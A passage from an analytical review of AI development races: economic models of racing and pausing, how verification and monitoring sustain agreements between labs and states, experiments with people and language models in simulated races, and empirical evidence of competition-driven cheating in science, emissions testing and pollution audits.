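Pacing is also harder to start late. If capability is already above the threshold, the firms have to pause and live with the hazard until safety catches up. In the example, with a hazard of 4%, a joint pause is worth more than a race only if it would last less than about two years. With *g* = 0.5, a two-year pause corresponds to capability leading safety by about one year of full-speed development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, describes a related effect when danger persists after development stops. Firms that already live with a severe background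 risk have little left to protect, so higher risk can prolong the race.

A hazard above 5% would make the firms pace out of self-interest, but only if both know how high it is. The condition for pacing has to hold for each firm separately, and a firm that wrongly believed the hazard was 2% would expect to gain from racing.

In other models, danger alone never restrains the firms. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the winner gains a large advantage and a catastrophe harms every player equally. This harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with waiting, so players race however large the catastrophe would be. Fudenberg and Koh's firms behave differently because a leader that slows down reduces the hazard for a while. Whether danger restrains a real developer therefore depends partly on whether it believes that slowing down would make a disaster less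 likely, or that a rival would cause the same disaster anyway.

### Faster safety progress

Fudenberg and Koh's model is also relevant to the objection that better safety research could make institutions unnecessary. In the model, faster safety progress widens the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrows the range for racing. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as a firm can develop capability.

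A faster-moving threshold need not make pacing more attractive than before, because it reduces both the danger of racing and the profit a firm gives up by pacing. Racing is less dangerous because capability pulls ahead of safety more slowly, and a firm that paces gives up less profit because the permitted speed is closer to full speed. As *g* approaches 1, the danger and the lost profit shrink in the same proportion.

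To continue the example, suppose the annual hazard rises by 0.3 percentage points for each year of full-speed development that capability is ahead of safety. At *g* = 0.5, racing is the only equilibrium. At *g* = 0.99, pacing and racing are both equilibria, but the chance of disaster in the first twenty years of a race falls from 26% to 0.6%. In this example, safety research does not end the race, but it removes most of the danger to people alive today.

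The result also depends on how the hazard rises. If it jumps to a constant level as soon as capability passes the threshold, both boundaries between the regions shrink towards zero as *g* approaches 1, so a given hazard rules out racing once *g* is close enough to 1. In both versions, the firms' choices do not affect how fast safety advances, so the model cannot show whether competition would slow safety research.

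### How much faster three labs race

Gan estimates the size of the problem in a scenario with three AI labs during a takeoff period, which begins with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, which lowers the hazard at every later stage, but it also means the labs spend longer with dangerous systems in use.

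In Gan's model, racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that limits every lab at once, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 6%. Gan chooses the rule that maximises the labs' combined profits, leaving out harm to anyone else, and it still cuts capability research to 0.06% of computing power. The labs nevertheless finish within six years because the model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months. A milder rule that delays completion by at most a year lowers the risk to 47%.

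A lab has two reasons to go faster than the common rule. First, arriving earlier gives it a better chance of winning the commercial prize. Second, its speed endangers all three labs, but it counts only the danger to itself, which is a third of the total.

Gan measures these forces by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly hazards added up) before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule, the answer is the monthly discount rate *r*, 0.25%. For a racing lab it is

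*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, κ measures how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs could lose. (This π has nothing to do with circles.) With *N* = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the answer is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. A racing lab thus demands 33 times as much safety from a month's delay as the common rule does.

How much of the extra risk comes from the contest depends on which force one removes first.

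| Three labs | Capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the shared-hazard effect closes only 39%, so the contest accounts for 65% of the gap on average. The two effects multiply each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger is more willing to take risks for any prize. Either weakening the contest or making each lab fully responsible for the hazard would therefore slow these labs a great deal.

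The risk also rises with the number of labs. Two racing labs take about 28 months and run a 53% risk. Four or five labs put all the computing power they can into capability research, and the risk is 81%.

### Safety spending, lone restraint and open source

Requiring every lab to spend 25% of its computing power on safety lowers the risk only to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% if the labs also follow a common rule on capability research. The difference is partly because racing labs respond to the safety requirement by taking computing power away from customers and putting the remaining 75% into capability research. For this reason, Gan expects the audits in the White House accord of September 2026 to lower risk somewhat without slowing the race.

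Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of research yielded 1.5 times as much knowledge and the labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 51%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 59%. Across the improvements Gan tested where this comparison applies, faster racing cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. This risk compensation is much weaker than in the example where halving the danger of each shortcut doubled the total risk. On these numbers, technical progress is well worth having, but it leaves a large risk that a common rule would mostly remove.

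One lab acting alone reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If it cuts its capability research to the level set by the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same limit would achieve if it bound every lab. A smaller cut, to 10%, leaves the risk at 68%. Whether rivals slow down at all depends on how large the prize is compared with what each lab would keep without winning it. In Gan's main case, the two are balanced so that rivals do not respond to a very small cut.

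An idealised form of open source removes both forces without imposing a speed limit. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, all labs work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Because the frontier is shared, a lab that works faster also raises the speed and hazard of every lab, including its own. The labs then choose the same pace as under the common rule.

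Actual open-source releases are far from this ideal. A lab that publishes late keeps a head start, and one that does some research privately has a reason to speed up that research. Foreign rivals can also use the findings. Gan also interprets the catastrophe as AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, so the calculation leaves out misuse of what the labs publish.

### What the 75% depends on

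The 75% and the 18-month takeoff period are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes scenarios of AI development. Gan chooses the strength of the contest so that racing labs put exactly 50% of their computing power into capability research. The model is therefore not independent evidence that the labs would race at that speed, or that the contest is as strong as the calculation implies.

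Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers that chance to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The contest explains 69% of the gap if removed first and 20% if removed second, an average of 44%. The common rule keeps its advantage under this assumption, but the conclusion that the contest is the main cause no longer holds.

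In some cases no strength of contest produces the assumed race. The calibration fails if

- the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months,
- the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%,
- a 12-month pause at the start, which Gan assumes would cut the risk to 40%, would leave it above about 49%, or
- more than about 79% of the danger comes from having powerful systems in use and the rest from developing stronger ones.

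Some of these cases are plausible. Gan cites forecasts of the takeoff period with medians from 9 to 18 months, and surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5% to 10%. (The surveys do not assume a full-speed race, so the right figure for the model is probably higher.)

A failed calibration does not mean the labs would be careful. When the risk is very low, impatience and the shared hazard are enough to push them beyond 50% even without a contest. When the takeoff period is short and the contest keeps its original strength, they put as much computing power as they can into capability research. The precise figures are much less reliable than the finding that limiting every lab achieves more than restraint by a single lab.

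### Whether transparency helps

A firm can respond to a rival's new capability only after learning about it. Companies often use a model internally before releasing it, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. Profits and danger begin at deployment, which is also when the rival finds out. During the delay, a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a lead that its rival cannot undo by racing later. A longer delay increases the firm's gain from cheating.

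In the example with a constant hazard, pacing can survive a delay of up to about nine months if the hazard is 3.1% a year, and up to about four years if it is 3.5%. Pacing can survive any delay if the hazard is above 5%, but it can't survive any if the hazard is below 3%. Secrecy therefore matters most where pacing has little benefit. The invented rates are slow for the AI industry. If all of them were ten times as high, the longest tolerable delays would be a tenth as long.

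Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm can benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress. An external assessor working inside the company, such as the evaluation organisation METR, could shorten or remove the delay before rivals learn of that progress. Outside assessment can therefore reassure rivals that nobody is secretly speeding up, as well as find dangerous capabilities.

Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, found that teams can take more risks when they know how capable they and their rivals are. The results differ mainly because of when the teams act. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* describes Armstrong and colleagues' race as a static game in which each team chooses its safety level once. A team can therefore learn that it is behind and should take more risks, but it cannot use what it learns to reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival's speed. Fudenberg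 and Koh's firms choose repeatedly, so they can respond to what they observe.

The models also differ in their assumptions about capability and danger. Armstrong and colleagues assign capability at random, so learning a team's capability reveals nothing about how it has behaved. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, capability is the sum of a firm's past speeds, so a rival that sees it can tell whether the firm has kept to the agreed pace. In the older model, a weak team can also win by dropping its precautions, which increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh rule this out by making the hazard depend only on the leading firm's capability, so a firm that is behind adds no danger until it catches up.

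Both effects could occur in reality. A public ranking of unreleased AI models would show whether a leader was keeping its word, but weaker developers would also learn how far behind they were. An assessor could reveal less about these gaps by reporting only whether each developer was within an agreed limit, though neither theoretical model tests that arrangement.

Transparency can also do harm in a model where developers respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models firms that stop permanently and learn of a rival's stop only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, racing forever is an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. If the delay is short enough and each firm knows that the other is rational, every equilibrium ends in a stop.

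Faster news about a rival's actions can rule out stopping if each firm suspects that its rival would never stop. The firms might agree to stop on the same day, but with faster news, each loses less by continuing until it sees that the other has really stopped. If both do this, neither stops. Still faster news can solve the problem, because a firm that stops first can then expect a rational rival to follow quickly. In the paper's numerical example, news at intermediate speeds rules out stopping only if each firm thinks there is less than about a 12% chance that its rival is rational. The result is a warning about rivals that deeply distrust each other, but a weak argument against monitoring in general.

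Monitoring also costs money, and the amount needed can grow during a pause. Gan (2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*) models two countries that agree to stop advancing their AI capabilities. The agreement can hold if each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle region.

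The follower begins the pause six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that stood still, because it had been getting 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats could advance faster with each month. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The leader then has less time to respond to cheating, so it needs more monitoring to deter the follower from cheating.

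In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. If both countries instead commit to extra safety research that the other can verify, the agreement lasts 25.5 months. These durations depend on assumed values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs, so they don't predict how long a real agreement would last. But they suggest that inspectors would need to become faster or cheaper as computing power grew. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China, includes a five-year pause, which is about twice the longest duration in Gan's example.

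## Experiments with people and language models in simulated races

Models of races have to assume how developers respond to rivals, but researchers can also observe how people behave in a simplified race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, using a game derived from Han and colleagues' evolutionary model.

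### A two-player race for real money

The researchers recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and paired them at random. Each player ran an imaginary company. Players could see their rival's past choices, earnings, risk and progress, but not who the rival was. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, which gives an average of nine rounds.

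If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point per round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the 100-point prize for the company that was ahead at the end, which players split if they tied.

The penalty for Unsafe choices came after the race, when a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. Losers faced no such risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40% risk.

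Domingos and Han give formulas for the expected earnings of players who make the same choice in every round. In points, they come to:

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

At 10%, a player earns more by choosing Unsafe, whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player does best by making the same choice as the rival, as in a stag hunt. Two Safe players then earn far more than two Unsafe ones.

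Real players could vary their choices, though, so a player who always chose Safe was easy to exploit. A rival who chose Unsafe once and Safe from then on would finish half a step ahead. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, that rival's risk would be only 10%, and their expected earnings about 99 points.

### Predictions that failed

Before collecting any data, Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's attitude to risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often that player chose Unsafe. But players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choice of gamble did not predict their behaviour in the race.

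The researchers added the 10% group later, after noticing that people were not behaving as the original model had predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. However, the researchers tested the three risk levels at different times, and the groups differed in other ways, including nationality. South Africans made up 69% of the analysed players at the 10% level, compared with 23% at 60% and 43% at 90%. In regressions that adjust for nationality, the risk level has no significant effect.

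The study's headline findings therefore come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. Such analyses offer many chances to mistake noise for a pattern, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the findings. The overall rate of Unsafe play is also less striking than it may seem, because people clicking at random would have chosen Unsafe half the time, though players did have to pass a comprehension test.

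### Whether falling behind makes players less safe

The exploratory regressions estimate how the odds of an Unsafe choice change with the state of the race, using 2,888 decisions made from the second round onward by 338 players in 172 pairs. The strongest predictor is the rival's previous choice. If it was Unsafe, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe are about 1.8 times as high (log-odds coefficient 0.607), so a 50% chance would rise to about 65%.

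The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Each step a player is ahead lowers the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% (coefficient −0.296). This estimate is barely significant at the 5% level (p = 0.048), and it applies only if both players chose Safe in the previous round. If the player's own last choice was Unsafe, an interaction term of 0.466 raises the coefficient to +0.170, so the player is more likely to choose Unsafe when further ahead.

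Adding up the published coefficients for every combination gives:

| Player's last choice | Rival's last choice | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 26% lower |
| Safe | Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Unsafe | Safe | 19% higher |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 23% higher |

So players who were behind took more risks after a round in which both had been Safe, but players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves showed no such pattern. A simpler regression that averages over these situations finds no significant effect of position, and its estimate has the opposite sign but is small. The −0.296 estimate is significant only when the regression includes each player's first-round choice. Without it, the estimate is −0.238 (p = 0.113).

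"Drives" is also too strong a word for this evidence, which does not establish cause and effect. Unsafe choices move a company faster, so players who favour them for any reason tend to be ahead. Domingos and Han caution that their coefficients are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

The finding that players follow their rivals is more credible because it agrees with many earlier experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but it is not secure either. In the type of regression that the researchers preregistered, the coefficient for the rival's last choice falls to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). That regression gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, which may absorb some of the players' influence on each other.

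The experiment cannot show how much competition adds to risk-taking because every player had a rival. Measuring that would have required a comparison group of players who developed the same technology without a rival.

### Four strategies that explain some of the behaviour

To interpret these results, Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model. As in Han and colleagues' earlier model, members of a population tend to copy strategies that earn more, and the strategies include Always Safe, Always Unsafe and Conditionally Safe. Conditionally Safe players start with Safe and then copy their rival's last choice. The new model adds Conditionally Antisocial Safe, whose players start with Unsafe and then also copy their rival's last choice.

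If the members copy success reliably, Always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy at a 10% maximum risk, Conditionally Antisocial Safe at 60% and Conditionally Safe at 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models playing the same game, reports that the predicted share of Unsafe choices is 99% at a 10% maximum risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. The people in the experiment chose Unsafe 64% of the time at a 10% maximum risk and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%.

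To fit the model more closely to the data, Domingos and Han made imitation much less reliable. When a member compares itself with another that earns 50 points more, it copies that member only 62% of the time in the fitted version, but almost always in the original. The fitted model reproduces the higher rate of Unsafe play at the lowest risk. But the researchers chose the four strategies after looking at the players' behaviour, so the fit explains these data and is not an independent test.

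The model's caution at 90% also has an odd source. Against an Unsafe rival, a Conditionally Safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It loses the prize but escapes the setback, and keeps about 17 points from a nine-round race. Two players who are always Unsafe expect only 6.8 points each. Losing therefore protects a player in this game, but it would not protect companies trailing a rival whose AI caused a global catastrophe.

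### Small stakes and risks that fall on others

The game differs most from the situation it represents in who bears the risk. A setback in the game costs the winner money and harms nobody else, while the most serious harm from AI would fall mainly on people outside the company. If a setback hurt bystanders instead and the winner kept the prize, a selfish player would do best by choosing Unsafe at all three risk levels. But many people who would gamble with their own £2 might refuse to gamble with a stranger's. The experiment cannot show whether selfishness or this reluctance is stronger.

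The game also lacks a shared danger of the kind in Fudenberg and Koh's models, where a leading firm that slows down makes its rival safer as well as itself. The only reasons to choose Safe are to protect one's own winnings and perhaps to encourage the rival to choose it too. The experiment therefore does not test whether companies would slow down to avoid a common disaster.

The stakes were also small. The prize was worth £2, and players received a fixed £2 plus a bonus of at most £5. Some may have chosen Unsafe because it made a dull task more exciting. Larger stakes could make people more careful or make the prize more tempting, so it isn't clear which way the small sums bias the result.

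Anonymity probably made restraint harder. Players could not talk, make promises or build a reputation, and their race was over within minutes. AI developers publish commitments and deal with the same rivals for years. They also answer to investors, and many people, including some who work on safety, are involved in their decisions. The 56% in this game therefore can't tell us how often a company would skip a safeguard.

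Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation. They may be right, but they did not test any policy. They suggest further experiments with monitoring, liability, binding commitments and coordinated slowdowns. To test the claim that safety needs institutions, the most useful experiment would make Unsafe choices cost bystanders money and compare races with and without an inspector.

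### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues, who include Domingos and Han, had language models play the game and extended it to as many as five players. In the two-player races, each model played against a copy of itself. The table shows how often some of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds. A statistical model was also used to predict a language model's next choice from five facts about the race, including the rival's last choice. The last column shows how much the prediction relied on that fact, as a percentage of its reliance on all five.

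| Player | Unsafe choices | Weight of the rival's last choice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average but hardly responds to its rival. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. It therefore seems to respond strongly to its rival, but only because the rival's last choice indicates the risk level. Choosing by risk level is close to the best policy for two identical players, since at a maximum risk of 10% two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones.

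People also varied more than any single model did. Pham and colleagues grouped the opening five rounds by similarity of play and found eleven patterns. People produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 and 93% of those by Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two. A researcher who replaced human players with copies of one model would miss most of this variety, even if the averages matched.

A sensible-looking choice also doesn't show that a model has understood the game. Pham and colleagues checked 685 answers that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, gave to questions about the race. It was correct on 97.4% of questions about recalling the rules, but on only 22.2% of those about how a round changed the state of the race and 16.7% of those about calculating expected earnings. Qwen is not among the models in the table, so these scores are a reason to test those models but not evidence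 that they made as many mistakes.

Presentation also affected how the models played. When the researchers gave Qwen the same rules with different stories, its rate of Unsafe play ranged from 0% to about 33%. In several other models, changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with play. These results are compatible because a description in a prompt works as an instruction, whereas the gamble task measured people's existing attitudes.

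Armstrong and colleagues' model usually predicts more danger with more teams, but the language models showed no steady trend. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84%. Pham and colleagues do not interpret these figures as an effect of group size, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and number of players.

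The larger races show why the effect of position is hard to interpret. When GPT-5-nano was given no description of its executive, it chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suggest that the riskiest players had taken the lead by choosing Unsafe frequently. The same process could explain why people who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when they were ahead.

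Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models, prompts and settings they tested. They also warn against treating a Safe choice in the game as a measure of how safe a model is in general. Their results provide little evidence of how executives would behave.

### Role-played races between companies and states

Simulation games allow richer decisions than controlled experiments, but researchers have less control over the conditions. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) introduced a game, later named Intelligence Rising, to explore plausible futures, identify critical decisions and find gaps in research. Players typically form four teams, two representing governments, such as those of China and the United States, and two representing technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that a game takes about four to five hours and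 that the game's creators find the board version more instructive than the online one.

In each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research effort, without knowing what the others have chosen. The policy actions are open-ended, so a team can propose a treaty, for example, or something the designers didn't anticipate. A facilitator then resolves all the moves together, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.

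*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Races repeatedly destabilised the simulated world, and the interests of companies and their governments were hard to reconcile. Players often reached international agreements, but it was uncertain whether these would hold. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

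These patterns resemble the mathematical models' predictions but only weakly confirm them. The game puts players in a race from the start, and one of its stated purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. Facilitators decide what follows from the players' actions, so their views of how a race would unfold influence the outcome. The evidence comes from structured interviews with three senior facilitators about games they had run, and people tend to remember dramatic sessions better than dull ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as primarily a teaching exercise that is also useful for exploring possible futures.

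Such exercises are better at revealing questions that a model's designer may have missed. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise in which participants acted as senior US security officials during a massive cyberattack. Participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. Although the exercise did not simulate a race, it produced the useful hypothesis that the ability to identify an attacker quickly might matter more than a prepared response to any one of them. Smith and colleagues recommend such games for problems whose important factors are not yet understood, and they will not judge which policies are best until they have run each scenario many more times.

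Researchers could use Intelligence Rising to test whether inspection makes the game's fragile agreements last longer. They could give the players in half the groups, chosen at random, a reliable way to inspect each other's research, keep everything else the same, and record how long each agreement lasted. The players would still be acting, but the difference between the two sets of groups would measure the effect of inspection within the game.

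## Measured effects of competition and cheating in other fields

Scientists, garage owners and factory managers have careers and businesses at stake, while players in the simulated races stood to win a few pounds. In some of these fields, researchers can also measure the quality of the work without relying on self-reports.

### Scientists racing to publish first

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, often by crystallizing a protein and recording how the crystal scatters X-rays. They deposit the results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores each structure on objective measures, such as how much detail the X-ray data can resolve. Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition to publish first makes scientists less careful. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein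 (2025) found that the papers of teams that lose such a race receive 21% fewer citations.

The archive shows when several teams were working on the same protein at once, but scientists also hurry because of rivals who never appear. Hill and Stein therefore estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations its structure was likely to attract. They used facts available before the project began, such as the species the protein comes from and how many earlier papers discuss it. Promising proteins should attract more teams, and scientists who know this should rush.

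Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6% of the low-potential projects were in a recorded race, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential structures about two and a half months (11%) sooner, but the quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If scores follow a bell curve, that drop would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

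The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduces the gap by only a tenth, but size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Better evidence comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with depositing a wide variety of structures. They publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Subtracting this from the gap for other scientists leaves about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. The same comparison suggests that competition shortens high-potential projects by more than four months.

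Structures that ended up in a recorded race took about five months less than others but were of almost the same quality, which fits less well with the finding about quality. Hill and Stein argue that recorded races are a poor measure of the competition scientists expect. Their survey of 309 structural biologists supports this. Respondents put the chance of a rival team at 72% for a promising project and 57% for a less promising one, whereas fewer than 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a recorded race. The explanation is plausible, but it means the finding about quality depends on an indirect measure of competition.

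The survey also included a randomised experiment. Scientists told to imagine that a rival was almost certainly doing the same project said they would finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told to imagine having no rival. The first group's overall score for planned quality checks was only 3.4% lower, but the drop was 5% to 10% for repeating key experiments and running additional ones. These are stated intentions, and only about a tenth of the scientists contacted replied. A larger survey found similar effects in most of the other sciences it covered.

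Later teams recovered about three quarters of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. Each repeat usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeats have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

### Test stations competing for motorists

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions rules. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can attract motorists by passing cars that should fail. A motorist whose car fails is 11% less likely to return the next year, and the garage may then lose repair work worth far more than the test.

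*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million car tests from 2007 to 2010 at 11,423 stations. Each additional rival station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, raised a station's pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjusting for the car's model, age and mileage, the year and the neighbourhood. Since 93% of cars passed, the 0.07-point rise means that about one in every 100 cars that should fail passed instead for each additional rival. The first rival had about three times the average effect.

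The pass rate did not rise with the number of neighbours for stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. It also did not rise for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch garages. Both results count against innocent explanations for the overall pattern, such as stations with more neighbours serving motorists who look after their cars better.

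The most informative comparison is between older cars, on which mechanics can cheat more easily, and newer ones. A mechanic can erase the faults stored in a car's computer, but this also resets the computer's self-checks, which stay incomplete until someone has driven the car for a while. The test allows two incomplete checks on cars from model years 1996 to 2000, but only one on newer cars. Each additional rival garage raised the pass rate of the older cars by 0.25 points and had almost no effect on that of the newer ones. A slightly stricter rule seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, even though the garages still had the same reason to please their customers.

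Competition affected new stations most. During their first year, stations without nearby rivals were stricter than established ones, but each rival raised a new station's pass rate about four times as much as an established station's. Because 40% of new stations closed within a year, they may have had less to lose by taking risks, like the weaker teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

All this happened under an active regulator. In 2010 the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Stricter limits do not solve the problem either if inspectors can adjust the results. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* studied a state that tightened its emissions limits. More than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed as soon as the rules changed, which suggests that inspectors had adjusted their results.

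### Auditors whom the polluter chooses and pays

A garage has a reason to be lenient because the motorist chooses the inspector. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the client loses that choice. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. To prevent collusion, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit that would cost about 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical textile plant. At that price, some auditors probably took no readings.

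The researchers and the state's pollution regulator randomly selected about half of 473 plants for a reformed system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

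Towards the end of the trial, the engineers also took readings at some of the plants that had kept the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as exceeding the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the false reports put a plant just below the limit, where it would look legal without attracting attention. The share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit was:

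| | Auditors' reports | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was within the limit. The reform reduced these false readings by about 80%.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the reformed one. The result therefore isn't explained by more honest auditors choosing to work under the reformed system. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar pattern in finance, from a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

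The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and even with repeat readings, auditors known for leniency would win business if plants could choose their auditor. The trial is strong evidence for the four changes together, but it does not show that paying auditors from a central fund would be enough.

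Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extreme readings are given less weight. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limits. Its threats were credible because it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the trial. Accurate reports would probably have had much less effect if nobody had acted on them.

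The regulator's leaders approved the new rules in 2012 but did not put them into practice until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), a funder of the study. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the 2015 guidelines require random assignment of auditors.

### Volkswagen and the Soviet bioweapons programme

Garages and auditors were lenient to keep their customers. Volkswagen and the Soviet government went further and built systems to break rules they had accepted. The last two are single cases, so they cannot show how common such cheating is, but they can show how a check fails.

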